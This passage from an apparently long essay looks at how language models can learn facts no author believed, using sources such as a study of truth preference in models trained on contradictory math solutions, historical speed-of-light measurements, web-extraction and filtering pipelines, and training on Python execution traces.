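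These patients may have known more about their condition than their medical records showed. Someone who posts about crying all the time is presumably aware of being unhappy, and doctors often diagnose depression late. The model therefore partly detected what the patients believed about themselves. The pronouns are a better example of a sign people give without knowing it, since few people count how often they write "I".

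Other researchers have found similar signals for other conditions. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* reports that adding the Facebook posts of 999 patients to demographic information improved predictions for 18 of 21 categories of disease. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* found differences more than a year before a first psychiatric hospitalisation, and suggests that doctors might one day use such data much as they use an X-ray or blood test.

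The comparison with a blood test explains what goes wrong with the argument that opinions can teach only opinions. That argument assumes the world affects a text only through the writer's beliefs. But if $W$ is the state of Murdoch's brain, it affected her choice of words directly, whatever she believed about her health. Even someone who knew everything she believed could have learned something more about her brain from her prose:

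$$I(W;T\mid B) > 0$$

Next-token prediction somewhat favors models that pick up on this. Suppose one kind of writer uses "I" for 5% of words and another for 6%. If a model predicts 5% for a writer of the second kind, its loss is higher by an average of 0.001 nats per word. Over 5,000 words, this small difference adds up to 5 nats, enough to make the second kind of writer about 140 times as probable as the first if each word counts as independent evidence. Andreas's idea that models infer who is writing therefore extends to facts the writer is unaware of.

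Under the test for single tokens, these word choices would count as records, because a different brain with the same beliefs would have produced different words. Accepting that would save the claim about records, but almost every page ever written would then be partly a record, and the claim would no longer be specific to tables, logs and measurements. It seems better to admit that authored text can convey a truth that isn't among its author's beliefs.

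Most of what authored text can reveal in this way is about its author. Illness, tiredness, age and native language all leave marks on prose, but the weight of an ox or the number of births in a ward the writer has never visited does not. Somebody also has to connect the marks with their causes. Garrard relied on earlier studies of patients, and Eichstaedt and colleagues fitted their model to hospital diagnoses. A model trained only on novels might learn that some writers' vocabulary shrinks without learning that the cause is a disease.

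### Whether training favours answers that fit together

True answers to related questions follow from the same rules, while mistakes are often unrelated to each other. A model might therefore learn the truth more easily than the errors, and come to favour it even if both were equally common. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on contradictory solutions to mathematical problems. The final version of the paper withdraws several claims made in the first version.

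The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A program generated both solutions, so they are not strictly authored text, but they can stand in for two groups of writers who disagree. The errors were random in one version of the corpus and coherent in another, where a single false rule produced every wrong answer to a given type of problem.

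The expression $3(2x+5)-4x$ simplifies to $2x+15$. A random error might be a slip in the last step that gives $2x+11$. A coherent error might come from the false rule that $a(b+c)=ab+c$. That rule turns $3(2x+5)$ into $6x+5$, so the answer comes out as $2x+5$, and every other problem with brackets goes wrong in the same way.

#### How to measure a preference

Krestnikov shows that a model can give the right solution a higher probability than a wrong one without having any bias toward the truth, so comparing the two probabilities is a misleading test. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, and a model reproduces the overall frequencies, giving half its probability to the right answer and dividing the other half evenly among the wrong ones. Each wrong answer gets about 4%, so the right answer is more probable than any of them.

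Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong answers that the program could have produced. If the model gives the right answer probability $c$ and the $n$ possible wrong answers probabilities $f_1,\dots,f_n$, the right answer's share is

$$\frac{c}{c+f_1+\dots+f_n}.$$

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many wrong answers there are. A score above this null value indicates a preference for the correct solution. The scores below are averages over four training runs.

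| Model size (parameters) | Share against random errors | Share against a coherent error | Against a coherent error of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

A model with 86 million parameters assigned the right answer 59.0% of the probability when it was compared with random errors, nine points more than expected from its frequency. Comparing the right answer with only the one error that appeared in the corpus would have given 77.6%. For a model of the same size trained on a second corpus, in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the figure was 59.4%.

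The low scores of the smaller models are weak evidence about preference, because small models spread probability over strings they have never seen. As a related check, Krestnikov trained models on a corpus without errors. The largest assigned 99.7% of the probability to the right answers, but the smallest assigned only 64.1%.

Models of every size showed no preference for the truth over coherent errors. Their scores were slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and strings with fewer tokens tend to be more probable. The largest model scored within a point of 50% on solutions of equal length.

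Krestnikov also tested consistent falsehood in ordinary prose by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mixture of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true version in 46% to 49% of pairs. The simpler comparison is fair here because each paragraph had only one false version.

#### When the model can predict the error

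A further experiment used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and changed how the corpus chose its wrong answers. In one version, each wrong product differed from the right one by an amount taken from a fixed table of ten, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which entry to use. A model could learn this pattern. Other versions used the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or a calculation on all the numbers in the problem, which none of the models learned. These are the results on new problems at 474 million parameters:

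| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a calculation on all the numbers | 54.8% |
| By three digits | 48.8% |
| By two digits | 49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |
| By one false rule throughout | 49.9% |

The correct answer's share exceeded its frequency only when the model could not predict which error would appear. When a single digit was enough to predict the error, the correct answer's share fell to 43.4%, less than its frequency alone would give.

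When compared with only the wrong answer that the digit selected, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability, so the result does not show that this model believed the error. Roughly a third of the total probability went to wrong answers that the digit had not selected. Krestnikov notes that the low share might reflect less confidence in the right answer rather than a move toward the false system, and the saved results cannot distinguish the two. The random and one-digit corpora also contained different problems, so one set of models may have learned the mathematics better.

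#### The claims Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper argued that a model's preference for the truth grows with the complexity of the false alternative. Its main evidence came from corpora with several false rules. When the number of false rules rose from one to two, the share of pairs in which the models preferred the correct answer rose from 47% to 79%. But the correct answer's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule only divided the probability of false answers between two answers. Another test used a false rule with a table of up to 64 arbitrary numbers, and the correct answer's share of the probability did not rise with the size of the table.

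Krestnikov also withdrew the claim that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors, and the claim that coherent errors do better than the truth, a result that came from the difference in length. The remaining results show a modest preference for the truth over errors that a model cannot predict, but no preference for it over most errors that follow a rule.

In one exception, a false rule spoiled only the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. Models of every size gave the correct answer more probability than the false one, with 55.6% going to the correct answer at 86 million parameters. So a consistent error is not always as probable as the truth, and nobody yet knows which features of a rule determine whether it is.

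The division of probability among many errors was a nuisance for Krestnikov's purposes, but it matters to anyone who asks a model a question. It means the truth can be the most probable single answer even when the model has no overall preference for it, as in the exam where everyone made different mistakes. This is another case of pooling, which depends on the errors being different. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their most probable solutions, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right and those trained with coherent errors got 35.5%.

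### A mistake that everyone makes

In most of these experiments half the solutions were right. When Krestnikov made a coherent error more common than the truth, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs with 60% of solutions false, and in 90% of pairs with 80% false. But when there were four random errors for every correct solution, the largest of the main models still gave the truth 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the solutions. If all writers share a false belief, the error is coherent and the truth does not appear at all, so this kind of training gives no reason to expect the model to find it.

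Other beliefs might still expose the error. In a side experiment, Krestnikov added checks that linked the false rule to other kinds of task. The largest models preferred the right answer in 60.5% of pairs with the checks, compared with 51.4% without them. This is weak evidence because it relies on the pairwise test that caused problems elsewhere in the paper. But the idea is plausible, since elementary physics can cast doubt on the full-moon belief in the same way.

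So the claim that only records can push a model toward truths no author holds is too strong. It is more defensible if limited to facts about the world that all writers get wrong in the same way, when neither their other beliefs nor their wording reveals the mistake.

The number of human chromosomes was once such a fact. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists generally believed that human cells had 48, when the usual number is 46. Averaging their textbooks would have given 48, and general biology did not rule that figure out, since chimpanzees have 48. Nearly every author's own cells had 46, but that had no effect on what they wrote. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan corrected the number by preparing clearer slides and counting again.

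## How records are made, selected and filtered before training

The wrong figure of 48 chromosomes also came from observation. Theophilus Painter settled on it after examining cells under a microscope, and other biologists then counted 48 on their own slides. So a record can contain its makers' beliefs before anyone publishes it. Records go through several more steps before they become a model's training data, and in most of those steps people or programs alter some records and discard others.

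### Taking the reading

Suppose a thermometer at a harbour logs 3.2 °C at six in the morning. Somebody chose to measure only air temperature, once an hour, so the log omits any fog or a cold gust at 06:20. The instrument prints one decimal place, so if the air was at 3.1873 °C, the log loses the extra precision. A clerk who copied the reading as 3 °C would also drop the tenths digit, losing $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, if all ten digits were equally likely.

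When people read an instrument by eye, their habits affect the values they record. A manual blood-pressure gauge has a mark every 2 millimetres of mercury, so about a fifth of readings should end in 0, but staff tend to round the last digit to 0 more often than that. A model trained on the charts lowers its loss by predicting the extra zeros, so it learns something about how staff round as well as about the patients.

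Every instrument also needs calibration. Isaac (2022) points out in *Escape from Zanzibar* that a measurement first gives a result in the instrument's own units, and people need a model of the instrument to convert that result to a shared scale. He retells a joke about a retired sea captain in Zanzibar who fires a gun at noon each day. The captain sets his watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window, and the watchmaker sets his clocks by the gun. The watch and the clocks will agree every day, however far they drift from the real time. In a training corpus, the two men's logs would look like independent records that confirm each other.

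A thermometer that reads half a degree too high is a simpler case. As with the ox's thick coat, averaging can't remove the error.

### Measurements that agree too well

Beliefs can enter even careful physics. In 1935 Francis Pease and Fred Pearson published a speed of light based on nearly 3,000 observations with a rotating mirror. Albert Michelson began the experiment but died early in it. Isaac lists their result with later ones, and the last column compares each with 299,792.458 km/s, the value physicists have since adopted by definition.

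| Measurement | Speed of light (km/s) | Stated uncertainty | Difference from modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | ±6 | −18.5 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | ±15 | −21.5 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | ±10 | −21.5 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | ±14 | −16.5 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | ±9 | +0.5 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 | ±2 | +3.5 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | ±2.4 | −0.1 |
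| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | ±0.25 | +0.2 |

The first four average 299,773 km/s, more than 19 km/s too low, even though Anderson and Hüttel used a different method from Pease and Pearson. In 1942, the physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values of the physical constants, combined these and other results into a value of 299,776 ± 4 km/s. The measurements made after 1947 cluster about four of his standard deviations away from that value.

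In 1957, Birge noted that eight results from six investigators, using four methods, had agreed with each other about twice as well as their stated errors predicted. He thought this was because of when experimenters stop looking for faults. A new experiment usually has faults that put its first results far from the accepted value. The experimenter looks for faults and corrects them until the result comes close to that value. "Then he stops!" Birge wrote. Any remaining fault that pushes the result toward the accepted value stays in.

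Birge had helped to create the agreement. He sorted Pease and Pearson's observations into good and bad, and calculated the uncertainty of ±6 from only the good ones, which clustered more tightly. The full set gives ±13.3, which puts the modern value within one and a half standard deviations of their result.

Two sections ago, the world affected records without going through beliefs. For these measurements, the accepted value also affects what is recorded. As a simple model, suppose each newly published value lies four-fifths of the way from the truth to the accepted value, and then becomes the accepted value. An initial error of 17 km/s would fall to 13.6 after one experiment, 10.9 after two and less than 2 after ten. Every experiment adds information about the world, but a language model trained on the first few papers would minimize its loss by predicting a badly wrong value.

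The real values changed suddenly rather than gradually. A wrong value for the speed of light became much harder to miss once people were using it to work out where things were. During the Second World War, British engineers using a radar system called Oboe to guide bombers found that the official speed produced consistent errors in distance. Changing it to 299,787.6 km/s removed most of them. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting a similar American system for surveying, compared his radar distances with distances from ground surveys. When he could find no fault in the equipment, he calculated the speed that would make the two sets agree. Mary Jane Camplair, in a separate analysis for the Army Map Service, arrived at a speed within 0.1 km/s of his.

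Physicists now try to prevent this kind of bias with blind analysis, in which they decide how to process the data before seeing the result.

The speed of light is one of several such cases. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, a reprint of their 1986 study, describe six measurements of a quantity in particle physics that agreed reasonably well before 1973. Later, more accurate measurements have differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found a cause in the experiments. In the same study, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside ranges meant to exclude only 2%. In seven other sets of measurements, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

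Overconfidence of this kind can arise without experimenters leaning toward an accepted value. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024) finds that measurements of how fast the universe is expanding have long disagreed by more than their stated errors allow, and attributes this to underestimated statistical errors or missed systematic errors. Independent mistakes of that sort should scatter results widely, so the tight clusters are harder to explain without some influence from earlier values. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* regards the clusters and sudden jumps in Henrion and Fischhoff's graph of speed-of-light measurements as clear evidence of bias, but says the exact mechanism is hard to determine.

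A reference table of constants is further removed from the instruments, because a committee combines many experiments into each recommended value. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) quotes a remark that choosing the most probable value "necessarily demands a certain amount of judgment". *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) plots the values recommended since 1941 for the Planck constant, a basic quantity in quantum physics. They converge over the decades, but several jump by more than their stated uncertainties, as happened between 1950 and 1952. Such tables are partly records and partly authored text. A thermometer's raw log is closer to a pure record, but far fewer people copy it.

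### Results that never reach a page

A set of records can mislead even when every number in it is correct, because someone chose which records to publish. Suppose 400 maternity wards like the one described earlier, each averaging 20 births a night at every phase of the moon, keep logs for a year. By chance, about ten will have a full-moon average significantly above 20 by the usual statistical test. If only those ten publish, the printed tables will show an average of about 22.9 births at full moon.

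This figure follows from the standard error of an average over thirteen Poisson counts, which is $\sqrt{20/13}$, or 1.24 births. To pass the test, an average must be at least 1.96 standard errors above 20, and those that pass are on average 2.34 standard errors above it. Training on the published tables would push a model toward 22.9, which is closer to the folk belief of 24 than to the true value of 20, and only the 390 unpublished logs could correct this.

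Here researchers' and editors' beliefs about which results are interesting have shaped the corpus without changing any counts. Developers also select records, for example by choosing chess games based on the players' ratings, but they know the rule they applied.

Fabricated data are a different problem, because they look like records but come from someone's idea of what an experiment would have found. In 2002 an inquiry at Bell Labs concluded that the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön had committed extensive misconduct. The evidence included graphs of supposedly different experiments that shared the same random noise, which would have differed each time in real measurements. The unpredictable part of a record, which sets the noise floor in training, is also one of the hardest parts to invent convincingly.

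### Records written by language models

Language models can now convincingly imitate records in any quantity. A programming tutorial might show code followed by `finished in 0.42 s`. If a model wrote the tutorial and nobody ran the code, that figure came from the model's parameters and doesn't measure any actual run.

Other outputs have only one right answer. The sum of the whole numbers up to 100 is 5050, so a model that imitates a program's output and gets this number right does no harm. A wrong imitation may be worse than a human error, because the same model can repeat the mistake on thousands of pages. In Krestnikov's experiments, the truth had an advantage over errors that differed unpredictably from one another. There is less reason to expect such variety in pages written by a single model.

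Developers also have models reword real web pages before training, usually to make them clearer or to get more text out of them. In the invented football table, Northbridge beat Easton 2–1 in front of 18,412 people. A model might turn that row into "Northbridge won narrowly before a crowd of more than 18,000". The new sentence still reports the turnstile count, but it leaves out the last three digits and the exact score.

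A rewriting model can also change a figure toward the value it would predict. Suppose it replaced one in twenty of the ward's full-moon counts with 24, the popular figure. The rewriting alone would raise their average in the log from 20 to 20.2 and create a false lunar effect.

Developers use language models to rewrite training text on a large scale. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, an open dataset released at the end of 2024, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion that models wrote based on web pages. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 successor for mathematics, with 133 billion tokens, whose developers used a language model to clean text taken from web pages. These totals combine reworded measurements with reworded opinions and leave out the model-written pages that developers unknowingly collect from the web, so the number of imitation records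 in current training data is unknown.

### Turning web pages into text

A web page reaches developers as HTML, the markup a browser uses to lay out text, links and tables. A program called an extractor converts the HTML to plain text and is meant to remove menus and advertisements. Li and colleagues tested three extractors on the same pages.

The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for pages with at least one substantial table of data. They then ran each extractor on those pages and trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on each result. Each model's training data was 20% table pages and 80% ordinary web text. They tested the models on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables from Wikipedia.

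| Extractor | Usual effect on a table | Text kept from the table pages | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | Separates cells with spaces, sometimes merging columns | 62 billion tokens | 11.9 |
| trafilatura | Converts the table to Markdown (a plain-text layout), sometimes losing the contents of cells | 59 billion tokens | 3.7 |
| jusText | Removes the table | 21 billion tokens | 1.6 |
| No table pages added | – | – | 1.1 |

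The model in the last row was trained on twice as many tokens as the others, so its poor results were not due to a lack of text.

jusText decides what to keep by looking at the length of each block of text, how much of it consists of links, and how often it contains common words such as "the". A row of numbers has few common words, so it looks to the program like part of a menu. trafilatura's failure is harder to spot, because it kept nearly as many tokens as resiliparse. On one page about a Pokémon character, trafilatura preserved a table's headings but lost most of its entries. resiliparse kept the entries but damaged some numbers, so that a move with a power of 80 came out as "08080".

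The order of the three extractors stayed the same when table pages made up 10% or 50% of the mixture. With resiliparse, going from 10% to 50% raised the score only from 10.1 to 12.4. Neither of the other extractors scored above 3.7 at any proportion.

Li and colleagues also used the resiliparse pages in the last phase of training for DCLM-7B, an existing 7-billion-parameter model. Its score rose from 5.0 to 22.7, which closed 73% of the gap to Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size from Meta. The model lost a couple of points on general tests, but averaging its parameters with those of the original recovered most of those points.

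Li and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs enough times to measure how much scores vary by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a threefold gap that appears at all three proportions. They also could not rule out that other differences between the extractors, such as how much surrounding prose each one keeps, contributed to the gap. The test supplies the table along with the question, so it measures how well a model reads tables. A model could learn that skill from invented tables, and a good score does not show that it remembers any attendance figure or temperature from training.

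Developers would not have found the problem with general benchmarks. On a set of 22 standard tasks, smaller models trained on ordinary web pages averaged 28.3 with resiliparse and 28.6 with trafilatura, a difference well within the variation between runs. Developers who saw these results had reason to choose an extractor by other criteria. The open DCLM dataset uses resiliparse because the tool is fast. Nemotron-CC uses jusText because more of its text passed a later filter for educational pages. FineWeb, another large open dataset, uses trafilatura.

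Extractors damage blocks of code on web pages in similar ways. jusText often leaves them out, and trafilatura runs their lines together and removes the indentation. Printed results often appear in the same blocks as the code that produced them, so an extractor that drops or flattens the code is likely to do the same to the results.

### Rules that delete lists of numbers

After extraction, most pipelines apply simple rules to remove junk such as menus, error pages and strings of symbols. The rules do not mention records, but a log looks a lot like junk. Here is an invented page from the harbour station, with one reading for each hour of a day:

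```
Readings from the harbour station, updated every hour.
date time temp_C pressure_hPa humidity_pct
2026-03-14 06:00 3.2 1013.4 78
2026-03-14 07:00 3.6 1013.1 76
(21 more readings)
2026-03-15 05:00 2.8 1009.8 83
```

Google researchers wrote one influential set of rules for C4, the corpus used to train their T5 model, and DeepMind researchers wrote another for their Gopher model. The table shows how some of these rules, and a later one from FineWeb, apply to the complete page of 26 lines and 133 words.

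| Rule | The harbour page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C4: keep only lines that end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark | 1 of 26 lines qualifies | Deletes every reading |
| Gopher: at least 80% of words must contain a letter | 13 of 133 words do (10%) | Deletes the page |
| Gopher: the page must contain at least two of eight common words, such as "the", "of" and "with" | It contains only "the" | Deletes the page |
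| FineWeb: more than 12% of lines must end in punctuation | 4% do | Deletes the page |

C4's rule would spare the opening sentence, but C4 also discards pages left with so few sentences.

The readings could pass Gopher's 80% rule as part of a longer article. They contain 120 words without letters, so the page would need at least 480 words with letters. A football report needs less prose because half the words in a row such as "Northbridge 2–1 Easton 18,412" are names. Two hundred words of prose would be enough for 33 such rows to pass. The rule therefore tends to keep records that somebody has written about and to delete the unread logs that are most likely to contain facts no author knows.

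Logs with more words can also fail. In the line `06:00:12 ERROR disk sda1 temperature 61 C`, only five of the seven words (71%) contain a letter.

More recent open pipelines have relaxed some of these rules. FineWeb's developers dropped C4's line-ending rule because it removed about 30% of their tokens, but kept Gopher's rules and added their own. DCLM takes its rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset that also used Gopher's. Both pipelines would reject the harbour page. Nemotron-CC skips such rules for pages that its quality classifiers rate highly, but by then jusText has usually removed the tables.

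Pipelines also remove duplicates. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's in My Big Data?*, searched ten corpora and found that unusually common document lengths often came from near-identical pages built on a template. A station that publishes the same page every day with new numbers produces such pages. Whether a deduplication program would remove them depends on how much of each page is template.

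A classifier then usually scores the remaining pages for quality. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) examined how two such classifiers change the mix of formats in a web corpus of 200 billion tokens. Pages of structured data, such as tables and data files, made up 2.1% of the corpus. Their share was 2.8% in the text that scored highest with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which rates educational value, and 1.8% in the text that scored highest with DCLM's, which rates resemblance to a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Selecting text that resembles a chatbot's answers could also favour model-written pages over logs, though Wettig and colleagues did not test that.

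These percentages don't show how much each classifier discards. Wettig and colleagues selected about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens for each training run. Structured data makes up 2.8% of FineWeb-Edu's selection, which would be about 0.8 billion tokens, a fifth of the original 4.2 billion.

Developers who tune their mixture on popular benchmarks may cut structured data further. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of formats to predict the best mixture for two common tests, one of academic knowledge and one of common sense. The predicted mixture reduced the share of structured data from 2.1% to 1.4%. Neither test requires a model to predict a measurement, so the result doesn't show that the discarded pages were useless for that.

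Developers may keep a record in the training data without training the model to predict it. For example, when they train AI agents on transcripts, they may apply a loss mask, which keeps a program's output in the model's input but excludes it from the loss.

### How much is left

Nobody has published the share of training tokens that are records in the sense used here. The 2.1% figure for structured data is probably the nearest substitute, but the true share could be higher or lower.

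The measured share includes too much because Wettig and colleagues defined the format as any page with many entries of a common structure, which covers authored text such as glossaries and dictionaries. It also leaves a lot out because their classifier gave each page a single format. A final score in a match report counts as part of a news article, and a table of measurements in a paper counts as academic writing. They also measured the share after the Gopher-style rules had removed pages like the harbour log.

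The classifier also makes mistakes. It was trained on labels from a much larger model, and matched them on 91.8% of the pages where the larger model was confident. If it mislabeled 1% of all other pages as structured data, those pages could make up almost half of the category.

The figure constrains the share of records only loosely. Records would account for about 1.6% of this corpus if they made up half of the structured data and 5% of the news articles and academic writing, and about 3.3% if they made up nearly all of the structured data and 10% of the other two formats. Both guesses count whole entries, including column headings and other conventional text, so the share of tokens that an event determined would be smaller.

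If structured data made up 2.1% of the web pages in Olmo 3's mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens, it would still amount to about 94 billion tokens.

TabLib, a collection from 2023, contains 627 million tables from the code-sharing site GitHub and a single edition of Common Crawl, which supplied 219 million of them. Its makers did little filtering. The count is a lower limit on how many tables were publicly available, and does not show how many reached a language model. The 62 billion tokens that resiliparse kept in Li and colleagues' experiment include the prose around the tables, so they are an upper limit on the table text in that selection.

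Code collections contain plenty of program output, much of it trivial. In The Stack, a corpus of about 1.5 trillion tokens, mostly from GitHub, Elazar and colleagues found that the longest document was a data file of 26.3 million tokens. A sequence of ten zeros occurs 2.75 billion times, counting overlaps, so a single run of a thousand zeros contributes 991. Part of an address from which software downloads JavaScript packages occurs 1.42 billion times, mostly in files that installation programs write. Those lines are records by the test for single tokens, but a model can learn little from so many copies of them.

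Developers of code models therefore discard most data files. For StarCoder, a 2023 model trained on The Stack, they kept a file in the common data format JSON only if it had between 50 and 5,000 characters and more than half of them were letters. This removed about 98% of the JSON text. They kept some program outputs, though. The training data included notebooks, which are documents that mix notes, code and results, with a special marker before the output of each piece of code.

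## Program outputs, logs and execution traces

The printed results in such notebooks are among the cleanest records there are. Once the code is written, the code, its input and the interpreter determine the output, whatever the programmer expected. Nobody has to read a dial or calibrate an instrument, and anyone can usually repeat the run and compare the results.

### A program that does not do what its author meant

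This invented function should calculate how often the home side won. In the list of results, "H" stands for a home win and "A" for an away win.

```python
def home_share(results):
    wins = 0
    for r in results:
        if r == "H": wins =+ 1   # add one for each home win
    return wins / len(results)
```

The programmer meant to type `+=`, which adds to a running total. In Python, `wins =+ 1` just sets `wins` to 1, so the total never gets any higher. An execution trace, which is a step-by-step written record of a program's variables and outputs as it runs, makes the mistake easy to find. Here is what happens with three home wins and one away win:

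| Match | Result | `wins` if the comment were right | `wins` in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | H | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | H | 3 | 1 |
| Value returned | | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The comment and the trace first differ at the second match. A programmer who tested the function on a list with only one home win would get the right answer and keep believing the comment. The output also depends on the interpreter. Python 2 drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so the same five lines return 0 there.

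By the test for single tokens, the comment and the code are authored text, and the returned "0.25" is a record.

Code collected from the web probably contains few disagreements as plain as this one. Programmers who notice a wrong result usually fix the function before publishing it, and some pipelines delete the error reports that remain. Developers who want many unexpected outputs have to run the code themselves.

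### Training on traces

Python makes traces easy to collect. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. A developer registers a function, and the interpreter calls it whenever the program enters a function, reaches a new line, returns a value or hits an error. Each call includes the current values of the local variables.

Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team used this kind of data to train Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters. The team's report, *CWM* (2025), describes traces of more than 120 million Python functions from online sources. The team generated inputs for the functions through automated random testing and by prompting another language model. Many of the inputs therefore came from that model, but the Python interpreter computed every value that followed.

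The traces went into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final tuning. Each example starts with the source code. The executed lines then alternate with lists of the local variables and their values, and an ellipsis replaces any value that has not changed. In a trace of `home_share`, the bug would appear as an ellipsis beside `wins` at the second match, where, according to the comment, the value should be 2.

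The team also wanted runs that went wrong, so it had a language model write 262,000 solutions to programming-contest problems, keeping a balance of correct and incorrect ones, and traced those that did not run for too long. It also collected 3 million transcripts of a software agent, a language model that types commands and reads the results. In 45% of these transcripts, the agent's task was to repair a bug that the team had planted in working code, for example by swapping two variables or replacing an operator. The team checked that each planted bug made the program's tests fail, and it kept transcripts whether or not the agent succeeded.

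Another 75 million examples retell traces in ordinary English. A language model wrote them, and the team discarded any whose final answer differed from the real output. A retelling that passed this check could still contain a wrong step in the middle.

Code World Model solved 65.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, when it could make several attempts and pick one. That figure is weak evidence about the effect of training on traces, since the model had also been through a lot of reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. Beck and colleagues measured the effect more directly by training models to predict a program's state after a debugger command, such as "step over this call" or "run to this line". Their 32-billion-parameter model predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for the main commands. A 1.8-billion-parameter model that they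 trained from scratch correctly predicted the output of 57.7% of the short Python functions in the CruxEval test.

They also trained the models to work backwards from a state to an earlier one. This has no single right answer, because many different lists give the same result when sorted. A trace contains the starting point that was actually used, which even a perfect model could not infer from the end state alone.

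### Where predicted runs go wrong

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, had Code World Model write out traces of short programs and compared its answers with real runs. It was right on 85.0% of 800 CruxEval problems and 91.4% of 723 from another test, HumanEval. (Meta's team reports 94.3% on CruxEval outputs under its own set-up.)

Some failures occurred because the trace was too long. A trace lists the variables after every line, so a loop that runs many times can make the trace exceed the 8,000-token limit before the program finishes. This happened with 4.1% of the HumanEval problems.

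Strings, meaning pieces of text, made up 46% of the correct outputs on CruxEval but 73% of the errors. Rahmani then nested functions inside one another, so that each worked on the result of the last. With non-string data, such as numbers and lists, the model got all 70 problems right at a depth of five. It did much worse with strings, although Rahmani had chosen functions that the model handled correctly 95.3% of the time on their own. The last row below shows what accuracy would be if each call independently had that same 95.3% chance of being correct.

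| Nested string functions | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75% | 58% | 39% | 25% |
| Expected from independent errors | 91% | 87% | 82% | 79% |

Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. On its own, "-." is a single token, but that token does not appear when "a-.-.b" is tokenized, so a model asked to split the longer string at every "-." has no matching token to find. The explanation is plausible, but strings probably also get longer and stranger with each nested call, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

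Another test followed five variables as they exchanged values up to 128 times. Accuracy collapsed in runs longer than 64 steps. The model had usually invented a command that was not in the program, rather than misjudged what a command did, and every later value was then wrong. When Rahmani supplied the true command at each step, the model still had the right values after 128 steps in 90% of runs. If the risk was the same at every step, the error rate was about one in 1,200 steps. Training on traces had taught the model very well what these assignments do, but not how to keep its place in a long program.

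### Outputs that look like noise

A computer can fully determine an output that a language model cannot predict. A hash function, for example, turns any text into a short, random-looking string. The common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin `2cf24dba`, and "Hello" into 64 characters that begin `185f8db3`. Each character is one of 16, so a model that can only guess has a loss of $64\ln 16$, or about 177 nats, on every hash. That is about five hundred times the 0.354 nats that the folk belief about the full moon added to a line of the ward's log.

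A short program computes the hash from the text almost instantly. But a language model does only a fixed amount of computation before each token, unless it writes out its working. Training also cannot approach the right procedure gradually, because a procedure with one small mistake predicts the hash no better than a guess. If a file lists the hash first, the model has to predict the text from the hash, which is harder still because nobody knows a method much better than trying one text after another. This is an extreme case of Yudkowsky's point that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it.

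Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give this limit a mathematical form. They consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to some data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once you have the program. The length of the best program, $S_T=|P^\star|$, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure a learner with that much time can extract. The remaining term, $H_T$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data still looks random to such a learner.

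A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of $k$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that if no fast algorithm can tell the result from true randomness, apart from a tiny advantage $\varepsilon$, then for fast learners

$$n-2-n\varepsilon < H \le n+c, \qquad S\le c+n\varepsilon,$$

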